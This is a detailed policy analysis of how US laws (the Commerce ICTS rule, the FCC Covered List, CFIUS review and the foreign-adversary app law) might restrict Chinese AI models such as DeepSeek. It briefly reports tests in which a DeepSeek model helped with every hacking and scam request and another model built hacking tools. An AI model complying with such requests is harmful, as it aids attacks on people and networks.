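In June 2024 Commerce barred Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company whose antivirus software many Americans had long used, from doing business in the United States. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, and Commerce concluded that the Russian government could exploit both. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September. The ban also covered Kaspersky code in other companies' products.

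Commerce did not penalise people who kept the antivirus program on their computers. It had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. The department could end most use of the product by acting against one supplier. Commerce says that each of its reviews up to December 2024 covered everything one company provided, instead of individual sales. If it took the same approach to DeepSeek, a single determination could cover the company's app, programming interface and published weights.

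Commerce proposed an industry-wide rule for cars in September 2024 and finalized it in January 2025. The rule bars certain hardware that connects passenger cars to outside networks, and software for connectivity or automated driving, if they have a sufficient link to China or Russia. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions Sought on More Chinese Goods*, the software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Automated driving software generally depends on trained neural networks, so this rule is the closest Commerce has come to banning Chinese AI.

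The car rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose complete human-readable source code anyone may use, change and share. The exemption ends if a company modifies the code for proprietary purposes and keeps the result private. Applied to AI, that distinction would protect someone who runs DeepSeek's weights unchanged, but probably not a private product such as Composer 2, which Anysphere reportedly built on Moonshot's weights. A developer could not be sure of the exemption even for unchanged weights, since nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

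### Why Commerce has not acted on Chinese models

Representative Moolenaar asked the ICTS office for a rule on Chinese models in January 2026. Five days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration had pushed out two of the office's key officials, according to *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026). The next month, Representative Dingell (2026), a Michigan Democrat, wrote to Lutnick to ask how the office would keep working, citing reports that it had lost senior leaders after internal pressure.

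The office had a long agenda before then. Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) describes its 2024 list of 16 technology areas to consider and its early work on drones, cloud computing and data centres. On his first day back in office, President Trump told Commerce to consider extending the rule to more connected products. The administration later halted the drone rule. Law360 reports speculation among lawyers that the office was too slow for the White House because it tried to write narrow rules and weigh their effects.

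Relations with China are a better-documented explanation for the ICTS office's inactivity. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The listing would have restricted what Americans could send to DeepSeek but would not have stopped them from using its models. If officials were unwilling to take that step, they were unlikely to approve a ban on the models. This explanation is an inference, because no official has publicly given it as the reason.

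In November the administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, a milder measure than a ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the aim as discouraging reliance on the technology without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, which might never become a formal rule.

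Pressure for stronger action has grown. In an August article, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence policy, cited tests by Commerce's AI testing centre in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while American models refused nearly all of them. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee described a new open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. An American competitor had found that the model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but this did not stop it from publishing the weights for anyone to download.

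Even strong critics of Chinese AI do not always turn to the ICTS rule. When Cotton (2026), the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick about Chinese models in July, he asked for strict controls on chip exports, a ban on federal contractors' use of the models, and support for American open models, but did not mention the ICTS office. Another Republican, Tim Scott, has proposed a bill to strengthen the office by establishing it in statute and putting it under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, according to the Senate Banking Committee's summary, *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026).

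### How the Covered List works

The FCC tests and approves electronic devices, chiefly to make sure that their radio emissions do not cause interference. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, added a security function. It requires the FCC to publish a list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC cannot decide by itself what belongs on the list. As Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) explains, it needs a determination from one of four sources:

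- an interagency body in the executive branch with national security expertise;
- the Commerce Department, acting under Executive Order 13873;
- Congress, through equipment identified in a defence authorisation act;
- a national security agency, such as the Pentagon or Homeland Security.

The FCC must act on a determination once it receives one, and the law firm Steptoe calls this role non-discretionary. The White House can therefore control the process from the start by convening an interagency body, as it did for drones and routers. According to Mondaq, the FCC received the router determination on Friday, March 20, 2026, and updated the Covered List the following Monday.

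Because Commerce is one of the four sources, the ICTS rule and the Covered List can work together. After the Kaspersky ban, the FCC expanded an existing entry for the company's software. In May 2025, it asked for comments on listing the car technology that Commerce had already restricted. Since then, the administration has sent product classes straight to the FCC while the ICTS office was studying them.

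When the FCC adds equipment to the Covered List, it stops authorising new models of that equipment, and companies cannot import or market devices that lack a required authorisation. Phone and internet companies also cannot use FCC subsidies to buy, maintain or operate listed equipment, and they must report each year whether they have acquired any. Owners can keep using their devices. Shops can usually keep selling models approved before the listing, although the FCC has begun to remove that protection. On June 26, 2026, it banned the import and marketing of older models of equipment that it had listed in 2024 or earlier. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes this as closing a loophole.

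### From named companies to whole product classes

The first Covered List, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Until late 2025, new entries also named particular companies, in keeping with the law's original concern about suppliers that a hostile government could control. Congress set a deadline for a security decision on drones from two Chinese companies, DJI and Autel. The determination that followed in December 2025 covered both companies and every drone produced abroad.

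| Date | New restriction | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and their critical components, including software | The FCC exempted drones that the Pentagon had vetted and those that met a domestic-content test in January, and toy drones in June |
| March 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers | The Pentagon granted 17 conditional approvals in about three months |
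| July 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for the grid | The FCC removed inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit in August |
| July 2026 | Foreign-produced advanced robots | The FCC granted the first waiver in October |
| July to October 2026 | Devices that contain components from listed companies | Intel received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots |

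"Foreign-produced" covers more here than many buyers would expect. A product counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of its component cost. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that a device designed in the United States and assembled elsewhere is foreign. The restrictions make no exception for allies, so a Canadian robot needs the same permission as a Chinese one. The firm adds that most observers still take China to be the target. The "foreign-produced" wording may help explain how the administration could keep adding to the Covered List while avoiding open action against DeepSeek, since a product-class listing, unlike an ICTS ban, does not have to identify a foreign adversary.

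In July the FCC proposed banning a product's components as well as the finished product, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. Steptoe describes the proposal as covering "logic-bearing hardware components", meaning parts such as chips that process instructions. If the FCC would refuse to authorise a listed company's device, it would also refuse another company's device that contained the listed company's chip. By October the agency had started to enforce a version of this policy, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* also covered the change.

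### Conditional approvals

A company can ask the Pentagon or Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a product or group of products from a class listing. For robots, only the Pentagon decides. Applicants must disclose their ownership, including everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more and any foreign government support, according to *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* by Allen, Egan and colleagues. They must also list every component with its country of origin and explain why they do not make the product in the United States. Finally, they must submit a dated plan for moving production there and report on it every quarter.

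Approvals for routers last up to 18 months, so a company must return to the government with evidence of progress. The plan for American factories has little to do with whether a particular device is safe. The Pentagon can in effect require companies to invest in the United States as a condition of selling the product, and no published score or test guarantees approval. Loesel's warning about licences for AI models applies here, because officials can attach other conditions to a permission they justify by security.

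### The dispute over using the FCC

FCC officials describe the new role as a return to the agency's origins. Adam Chan, who directs the FCC's Council on National Security, told a Hudson Institute audience in April 2026 that the agency's founders saw it as "very much a national security agency" (Broadband Breakfast, via longform.social). FCC chairman Brendan Carr was still defending the expansions in October (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

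Supporters' best evidence is the history of Huawei and ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts that Congress's intelligence committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. DJI's drones spread the same way among police departments, farmers and power companies. Listing products quickly helps in such cases because each month of delay adds equipment that someone will have to replace.

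Some supporters think the FCC has been too cautious. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argues in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that listed companies remain in the American market through parts in other firms' devices. The Foundation for American Innovation opposed a challenge to the drone listing in its own *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), citing the dangers of DJI and Autel.

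Critics accept that some products are dangerous but object to the breadth of the entries and the lack of public deliberation. The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued that the FCC followed a careful process that made its expertise useful when it dealt with Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022. He argued that it abandoned this process when it banned routers. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, estimates that the 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its further proposals. CCIA's members would bear some of these costs, and the estimates do not account for any attacks that the listings might prevent.

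The FCC's own corrections support the critics. It exempted some drones about two weeks after listing them all. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that in August the agency reversed much of the inverter entry less than a month after announcing it. In the new determination, published by the FCC (2026), the Pentagon reasoned that Congress had given some of these products a tax credit for domestic production, so the government should not treat them as foreign. Officials could have learned this from the industry before acting. The errors hurt any company that had to stop launching a product while it waited, though a defender could reply that the FCC fixed them quickly and that nobody lost the right to use an existing device.

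The FCC's legal authority is also in doubt. Law360 (2026) reports that many lawyers believe the agency has gone beyond its statute, and that a House China committee report said its rules test "the outer limits of its authority". The committee concluded that new legislation was necessary. Any company that sues must first answer the FCC's argument that it has to appeal within the agency.

### A robot, an app and a download

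#### The robot

The Covered List comes closest to AI models in its July entry on robots. The entry covers a mobile machine that weighs more than 4.4 pounds, can operate at a distance from its human supervisor, and has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. Allen and colleagues note that the software may run "either locally or remotely", and Morrison Foerster specifies that it includes AI models. A robot dog whose model runs in a data centre can therefore be a listed device.

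But the model is only one part of the definition, and its origin makes no difference. A robot built in Shenzhen needs a conditional approval even if it uses an American model, while one built in Ohio from mostly American parts does not, even if it runs Alibaba's Qwen. Free weights would not affect the 65 percent test because they would add nothing to the cost of the robot's components. The Pentagon can consider a foreign-built robot's software when its maker asks for approval, since applicants must state where the onboard software comes from and who updates it. This is an indirect way to keep a Chinese model out of one class of machines, and it does not apply to other computers.

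#### The app

The FCC can refuse to authorise a device, but a chatbot has no device of its own. It runs on a phone or in a browser, and the agency authorised the phone before its owner installed anything. The FCC can put software on the Covered List, as it did with Kaspersky's, but the Secure Networks Act covers only equipment and services essential to advanced communications, such as broadband. Even if the FCC listed DeepSeek's chatbot, the subsidy ban would affect only carriers that spent FCC money on it. A determination against phones that come with a particular Chinese model preinstalled would have more effect, and would also stretch the law further than any entry so far.

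The ICTS rule fits the chatbot closely. It applies to a "connected software application", which a copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile defines as software for a user's device that can collect, process or transmit data over the internet. DeepSeek's app does all three. Under the rule, Commerce is to consider the number and sensitivity of an app's users, what data the app collects, whether it enables spying, and whether independent auditors check it. If these factors weighed against the app, Commerce could follow the Kaspersky model and prohibit new accounts, updates, app-store distribution and paid access through the programming interface. It could also let the service continue under conditions, such as requiring a trusted American company to store the data.

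Commerce acts under IEEPA, so a court could hold that a ban on a chatbot unlawfully restricts information, the same weakness that defeated the 2020 TikTok orders. The Kaspersky case is a weak precedent on that question because people do not use antivirus software to read, learn or talk. A determination based on risks to the device or to company networks would resemble that case more closely than one based on what the chatbot writes about Taiwan.

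#### The download

The hardest case is a company in Virginia that downloaded DeepSeek's weights last year and has had no contact with DeepSeek since. The Covered List does not help here because the company's servers are the same machines whatever model they run. As written, the ICTS rule covers both the download and the later use. It counts the end user as a party to a transaction and does not require a continuing relationship with the developer.

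The obstacle is again IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in the property. Commerce's rule includes any interest "of any nature whatsoever", but that wording cannot give Commerce more power than the statute does. The government's position is stronger if the developer keeps a commercial interest in the product. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If an American company signs such an agreement, Commerce can point to a clear foreign interest.

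Kaspersky's software needed updates and a carmaker has to build new cars, so Commerce could enforce both bans at an identifiable point, but a model's weights keep working indefinitely without the developer. The committee warns that a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to find than a Huawei radio on a tower. Commerce's realistic targets would be the cloud companies that offer Chinese models to many customers, and software makers such as Anysphere. A ban that applied to them would end much of the commercial use but would miss anyone who kept a private copy.

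Commerce could learn more about that use without banning anything. The ICTS rule lets the Secretary require "any person" to report under oath on a transaction and hand over contracts and records. The Secretary could ask the largest cloud and software companies which Chinese models they run, for which customers, and whether the developer still supplies updates or receives payment. The answers would go to the government rather than to the public, as they would under the disclosure plan. They would show how many American copies still depend on a Chinese company and how many are downloads with no remaining link.

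## Review of foreign investment in AI companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, handles cases where a foreign investor buys into an American AI company and asks to see how its models work. It has clear authority over many foreign stakes in AI developers, but none over a model whose developer has no foreign investor. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rule, which deals with technology that Americans get from a foreign adversary, does little about foreign investors in American companies. Separate limits apply to American investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would update them.

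### Which investments it can review

Congress gave the President power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, in section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Before a 2018 reform, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Section 721 defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, so an investor can have control with far less than half the shares. The Congressional Research Service (2020) attributes the reform to concern about Chinese and other foreign investment in American companies with advanced technology.

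The reform added smaller stakes in companies that run critical infrastructure, develop critical technologies or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS can review such a stake if the investor gets any of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a member;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data.

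A foreign fund could therefore invest a billion dollars in an AI developer without CFIUS having the power to review the deal, as long as the fund gained neither control nor any of these rights. If the fund took a board seat, CFIUS could probably review the deal even if the developer's models did not count as critical technology. The regulations also cover companies that hold certain health, financial and other personal data on more than a million people, and users tell popular chatbots a great deal about these subjects.

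### From filing to prohibition

1. The investor and the company file with CFIUS. Most filings are voluntary. A declaration of about five pages gets a response within 30 days, while a full notice begins the process below.
2. CFIUS reviews the deal for up to 45 days. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to analyse the threat.
3. If a risk remains, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days, and can add 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
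4. At any point in the review or investigation, CFIUS can suspend a pending deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or refer the case to the President.
5. The President has 15 days to announce a decision. He can prohibit the deal, and can go to court to make an investor sell a stake it has already bought. He must first find credible evidence that the investor might threaten national security, and that no other law except IEEPA gives him adequate power.

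The full process can take 120 days after CFIUS accepts a notice. Courts can't review the President's findings, although *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) allows companies to contest the procedure. Skipping a voluntary filing is risky because CFIUS can open its own review of an unreported deal years after it closes. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false or incomplete information or seriously violated a condition of the clearance.

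### Critical technologies and the export lists

CFIUS relies on other agencies' lists of sensitive technologies rather than its own. The eCFR's *Critical technologies* covers listed weapons, nuclear equipment, and dangerous germs and toxins. It also covers items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls under an international agreement, or for reasons of regional stability or secret listening. The definition further includes emerging and foundational technologies controlled under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the provision Lutnick cited in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

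Export classification also determines who has to file. Until 2020, the duty to file over critical technology depended on whether the American company belonged to a listed industry, according to Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings*. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, it now depends on whether the company would need government permission to export the technology to the foreign investor. If so, and the deal gives the investor control or one of the rights above, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. The same test applies to the investor's larger shareholders. For example, a French company that is 25 percent owned by a Chinese national might buy an American developer. The parties would have to file if the developer needed a licence to send its technology to China, even if it didn't need one for France.

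The regulations separately require a filing when an investor at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive American business. Few stakes in the largest AI developers would be that big.

### What the June order did to Anthropic's investors

The June 12 letter was about exports, but on its face it also changed the rules for foreign investment in Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* explains that technologies controlled under section 4817 are critical technologies by statute. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS has taken the same position. If Lutnick's use of that section was valid, the letter made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 critical technologies and Anthropic a producer of them.

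The letter required a licence for every foreign person, so nearly every foreign investor would have met the export test. A Japanese fund that wanted to observe Anthropic's board meetings would have had to file, just as a Chinese one would. The main exceptions would have been approved investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, whom the regulations largely exempt.

The filing duty depended entirely on section 4817, because Lutnick's other legal basis, the rule on foreign military intelligence, does not make an item a critical technology. If a court had rejected the section 4817 basis and accepted the military intelligence one, Anthropic's foreign customers would have stayed cut off, but its foreign investors would have had no new duty to file.

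Section 4817 was also the weaker ground, since it is doubtful that Commerce had completed the identification process that the U.S. Code requires. Six days after Commerce's letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and warned that the order could set a precedent for investors (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global reports that Kessler later testified that Commerce's letter had not needed an interagency review. An investor could have argued that no filing was required because Commerce never validly controlled the models under section 4817. Few lawyers would have advised relying on that argument, since the penalty for failing to file can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

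The effect lasted only 18 days. The regulations fix a technology's status early, usually when the parties sign a binding agreement. In an eCFR example, a product added to the weapons list between signing and closing creates no duty to file. The letter therefore did not affect deals signed before June 12 or after Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. A deal signed on June 20 to close in August would have been harder to classify. The models were critical technologies at signing, but by August Anthropic needed no licence to export them, and the regulation does not clearly set the date for deciding whether a licence is required.

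A published control on models would matter much more than the letter did, because it would last and could apply to every developer above a threshold. Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* observed that Commerce had been slow to identify technologies under section 4817. On June 4, 2026, eight days before the letter, BIS sent the White House's regulatory office a draft rule that relied on that section, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The countries named in any such rule would determine which investors had to file. If BIS required a licence only for China, a Japanese fund with no large Chinese shareholders would not have to file.

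An AI developer can produce critical technology even if the control list has no entry for AI models, for example by designing its own advanced AI chips.

### Musical.ly, Rain AI and stakes in model developers

In November 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, for a reported price of up to $1 billion. It did not ask CFIUS to review the purchase beforehand, and it merged the app into TikTok the following year. CFIUS began a review in 2019. On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets that supported TikTok in the United States, along with its American users' data, within 90 days.

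The section 721 order on Musical.ly was on firmer legal ground than Trump's IEEPA order against TikTok, because section 721 lacks the exemption for information that led judges to block the IEEPA order. Even so, the section 721 order did not produce a sale. ByteDance challenged it in November 2020, and the court put the case on hold while the parties negotiated, so no judge ruled on it. The government extended the deadline for a sale twice and then let it pass. TikTok's American business eventually changed hands under the 2024 app law.

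CFIUS had more success with a smaller deal. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI. The California start-up was designing AI chips that imitate the brain, and its backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million funding round in Rain AI in 2022 and sold its shares to an American venture firm. CFIUS published no reasons. If the report is right, the committee undid a completed minority investment without a public presidential order.

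CFIUS reviews of foreign stakes in model developers are difficult to trace because section 721 bars officials from publishing what the parties file. Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Outsiders cannot judge whether CFIUS could review these stakes without knowing what rights each fund received.

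In June 2026 Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said that the committee asks whether developers train their models on personal data that could be misused, and also examines data centres (MLex, 2026). He added that companies are putting AI into so many products that it is difficult to treat as a separate technology. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS reviews, told MLex that AI agents able to plan and act on their own receive the closest scrutiny.

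### The America First Investment Policy

In a memorandum of February 21, 2025, called the America First Investment Policy, President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology. He also said the administration would stop using complicated, open-ended agreements to make risky deals acceptable, and that conditions should generally be concrete actions that a company can finish by a set date.

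The memorandum called for broader CFIUS powers, partly through Congress. These included authority over a wider range of emerging technologies and limits on foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". The memorandum also called for more power over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company starts a new business instead of buying one. If a Chinese developer opened a laboratory in California and hired researchers from American rivals, CFIUS generally could not review the investment unless the site itself was sensitive, because the developer would not have acquired an American business.

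A presidential memorandum cannot amend section 721, and the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* lists no amendments to it after January 2021, so the gap in review of greenfield investments remains.

The memorandum discourages open-ended conditions, but these are hard to avoid with AI companies. A company can sell shares or delete a database by a deadline, but it has to guard its model weights for as long as they are valuable, and it trains new models every few months. If officials follow the policy strictly, they will have to approve some AI investments with little protection or reject some that continuing supervision could have made safe.

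### What conditions on a deal can do

The statute allows CFIUS to accept a condition only if it expects the condition to resolve the security concern. Officials must consider whether the condition will work and whether they can verify and monitor the company's compliance. The conditions CFIUS would likely place on an AI developer have different weaknesses.

| Subject | What CFIUS could require | Main weakness |
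|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer keeps them on servers that the investor's staff cannot reach, and records every access | A single successful copy is irreversible |
| Staff | Approved employees run security, and the investor's board nominee stays out of technical meetings | The government depends heavily on the company to report its own lapses |
| Data | The developer stores Americans' conversations in the United States and denies the investor access | A model trained on the conversations may repeat parts of them |
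| Audits | An independent monitor inspects the records and tests the models | Nobody can read the weights to find hidden behaviour |

In August 2022, TikTok offered CFIUS a draft agreement that would have put American users' data in a separate subsidiary and had the American software company Oracle inspect TikTok's code. The government decided that it could not adequately verify compliance. It later told a court that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it. Model weights would be even harder to inspect, but access to them is easier to police because an auditor can check who opened a file without understanding its contents. CFIUS conditions would therefore be more useful for keeping an American model away from a foreign investor than for establishing that a foreign-owned model is safe.

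CFIUS can impose conditions only for a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If a Norwegian fund bought a stake in Anthropic, the committee could stop the fund from seeing the model weights. It could not properly require Anthropic to fix a jailbreak that any customer could already use, because the investment did not create that risk.

In practice, officials can bargain for more than that. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, it accepted a "golden share" that gave the President a veto over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. A developer that badly needed foreign capital might accept similar terms. But a developer could also turn down the investment, and CFIUS would then have no power over how it trained or released its models.

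### The three cases

DeepSeek built its hosted chatbot in China without buying an American company, so CFIUS has no acquisition to undo. In TikTok's case, ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, which already had an American business. CFIUS might be able to review a takeover of DeepSeek by another foreign company, since section 721 defines an American business as anyone engaged in interstate commerce in the United States. That would depend on how much business DeepSeek did there, and the review would concern the new owner rather than the dangers of the chatbot.

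When an American company runs DeepSeek's published weights in the United States, DeepSeek acquires no stake in the company, so CFIUS has no role unless a foreigner also invests in it. Even then, CFIUS could address what the investor might do, but not flaws that the model would have had anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. Investment review could detect at most a little of it, in companies that happened to be raising foreign money.

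CFIUS has no authority over foreign customers of an American company's closed model, because a subscription gives them no ownership. But section 721 fits foreign investors in the developer better than any of the other laws, because CFIUS can keep them from the weights without deciding whether a chat session is an export. CFIUS's authority would weaken if the developer sold shares to the public. A foreigner who bought a few listed shares would get a vote but no board seat or technical information, so CFIUS could not review the purchase. Anthropic had confidentially filed for an American stock-market listing by June 2026, according to Dawn.

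## The foreign-adversary app law

Section 721 did not separate TikTok from ByteDance, so in April 2024 Congress passed a law about the app itself. The House approved it 352–65 and the Senate 79–18. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act names TikTok and ByteDance, and lets the President add other apps that a foreign adversary controls. Its definitions describe social media, although the law otherwise seems well suited to a Chinese chatbot.

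### What the Act prohibits

The Act applies to the American companies that deliver an app to its users. It prohibits them from distributing or updating the app through an app store or similar marketplace inside the United States. It also prohibits them from providing hosting for the app there, which includes cloud storage, rented servers and the domain-name service that directs a browser to a website. A company that breaks the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American who used or updated the app as a result, so a store that supplied one million people could owe up to $5 billion. The Attorney General cannot pursue the users.

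ByteDance and TikTok come under the Act by name, along with their subsidiaries, whatever kind of app they operate. Another company's app comes under it only if all of the following are true:

1. The operator is a "covered company". It must run a website or app where people can create an account to "generate, share, and view" text, images or similar content. The site or app must have had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months. At least one user must be able to create or distribute content that other users can see, and at least one must be able to see content that other users generated. Companies whose sites exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt.
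2. A foreign adversary controls the operator. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if people or companies from those countries together own at least 20 percent of it. So does one that takes direction from them.
3. The President publishes a notice proposing to designate the app. At least 30 days before deciding, he also sends Congress a public report on the specific security concern and the assets the company would have to sell.
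4. The President determines that there is a significant threat to national security.

The ban begins 270 days after the determination unless the company first completes a "qualified divestiture". Such a sale must end the foreign control and rule out "any operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The President decides whether a sale meets that standard. He can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if binding agreements for a sale are in place. Before the ban starts, the company must give users a copy of their data on request, which for a chatbot would presumably mean their past conversations.

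Counting the report and the 270 days, at least 300 days pass before Apple or Google has to remove a newly designated app. In July 2024, President Biden delegated to the Attorney General the power to designate apps, but President Trump took it back in September 2025. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) assigns enforcement to the department's National Security Division.

### DeepSeek's app under the definition

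In early 2025, the Substack author pamannai, who claims no legal training, concluded in *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the U.S* that the Act probably does not cover DeepSeek. That conclusion holds for a basic chatbot, but coverage depends on how the app works.

| Element | DeepSeek's app |
|---|---|
| A website or app | Yes |
| Accounts for generating, sharing and viewing content | Users generate prompts and view answers; whether they "share" depends on the features |
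| More than a million monthly users | Very probably, since the Act does not limit the count to Americans |
| Users can create or distribute content that other users can see | No, if each person sees only their own conversation |
| Users can see content that other users generated | No, on the same assumption |
| Control by a foreign adversary | Yes, because the company has its headquarters in China |
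| Notice, report and determination | Up to the President |

The difficulty is in the fourth and fifth rows. A person who asks DeepSeek a question reads text that the model generated, which no other user wrote or can see. The Congressional Research Service (2024) summarised this part of the definition as covering apps that let users share content with each other, and a private conversation with a model does not fit that description.

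The analysis would change if the app let users publish conversations at links that others could open on DeepSeek's website. A user who published a conversation would be distributing content that other users could see. The government would also have to show that users could see content "generated by other users", and DeepSeek could reply that the model generated the answers. But the published conversation would include the prompt, which a user wrote. On a literal reading that is enough, because the Act requires only that one or more users be able to view such content. Congress used a "primary purpose" test for review sites but not in the main definition, so the government could argue that even a minor feature counts. A judge might still hesitate to treat a chatbot as a social network because of one sharing feature.

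A shared group chat would be a much clearer case, because an app that let several people talk to the model and read each other's messages would meet every part of the user-content test. Copying an answer into an email would not count, because the recipient would read it outside the app.

DeepSeek could probably avoid the law by removing its sharing feature. The million-user test covers the previous three months, but the sharing tests have no such period. The President must also publish his proposal before deciding, which would give the company at least 30 days' warning.

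The wording covers larger Chinese companies more easily. The user-content test applies to the company, and any one app it operates can satisfy it. Once a company is covered, the President can designate a "website, desktop application, mobile application" that it runs, and the Act does not say it must be the same app. Tencent operates WeChat, where users exchange messages. On this reading, the President could designate a Tencent chatbot with no sharing features but could not designate DeepSeek's. Tencent would no doubt argue that Congress meant the social app itself.

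ByteDance has even less room to argue that the Act doesn't cover it, because the Act names the company and applies no user-content test to it. Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance's AI model, Doubao, powers a chatbot of the same name. If ByteDance offered that chatbot in American app stores, the stores would apparently break the law even if the President made no new decision.

Even a valid designation would have a limited effect on DeepSeek. According to pamannai, DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China under its privacy policy, and the Act bans only services that companies provide inside the United States. Apple and Google would have to drop the app, and American hosting companies would have to stop serving it, but Americans might still reach the website in a browser. The Act also does not cover products that American companies build on DeepSeek's programming interface or published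 weights, because American companies operate those products. Nor does it cover an American developer's closed model, unless investors from the four countries own at least a fifth of the developer.

### *TikTok v. Garland*

The app law lacks the exemption for information that led courts to block the 2020 bans, so ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users challenged it under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge without dissent on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

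The Court first had to decide how strictly to examine the law. Judges apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its message, and the government must then prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech for other reasons gets intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They chose intermediate scrutiny because the Act singled out TikTok for who controlled it, and because the government's wish to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was unrelated to what those people said.

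The Act met that standard. TikTok could collect users' contact lists, private messages and the rhythm of their typing, and Chinese law lets the government demand data from companies. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to spy through the app because it had better methods. The Court did not require proof that China had already obtained the data, and gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that China might. The Court also stressed that a sale would lift the ban.

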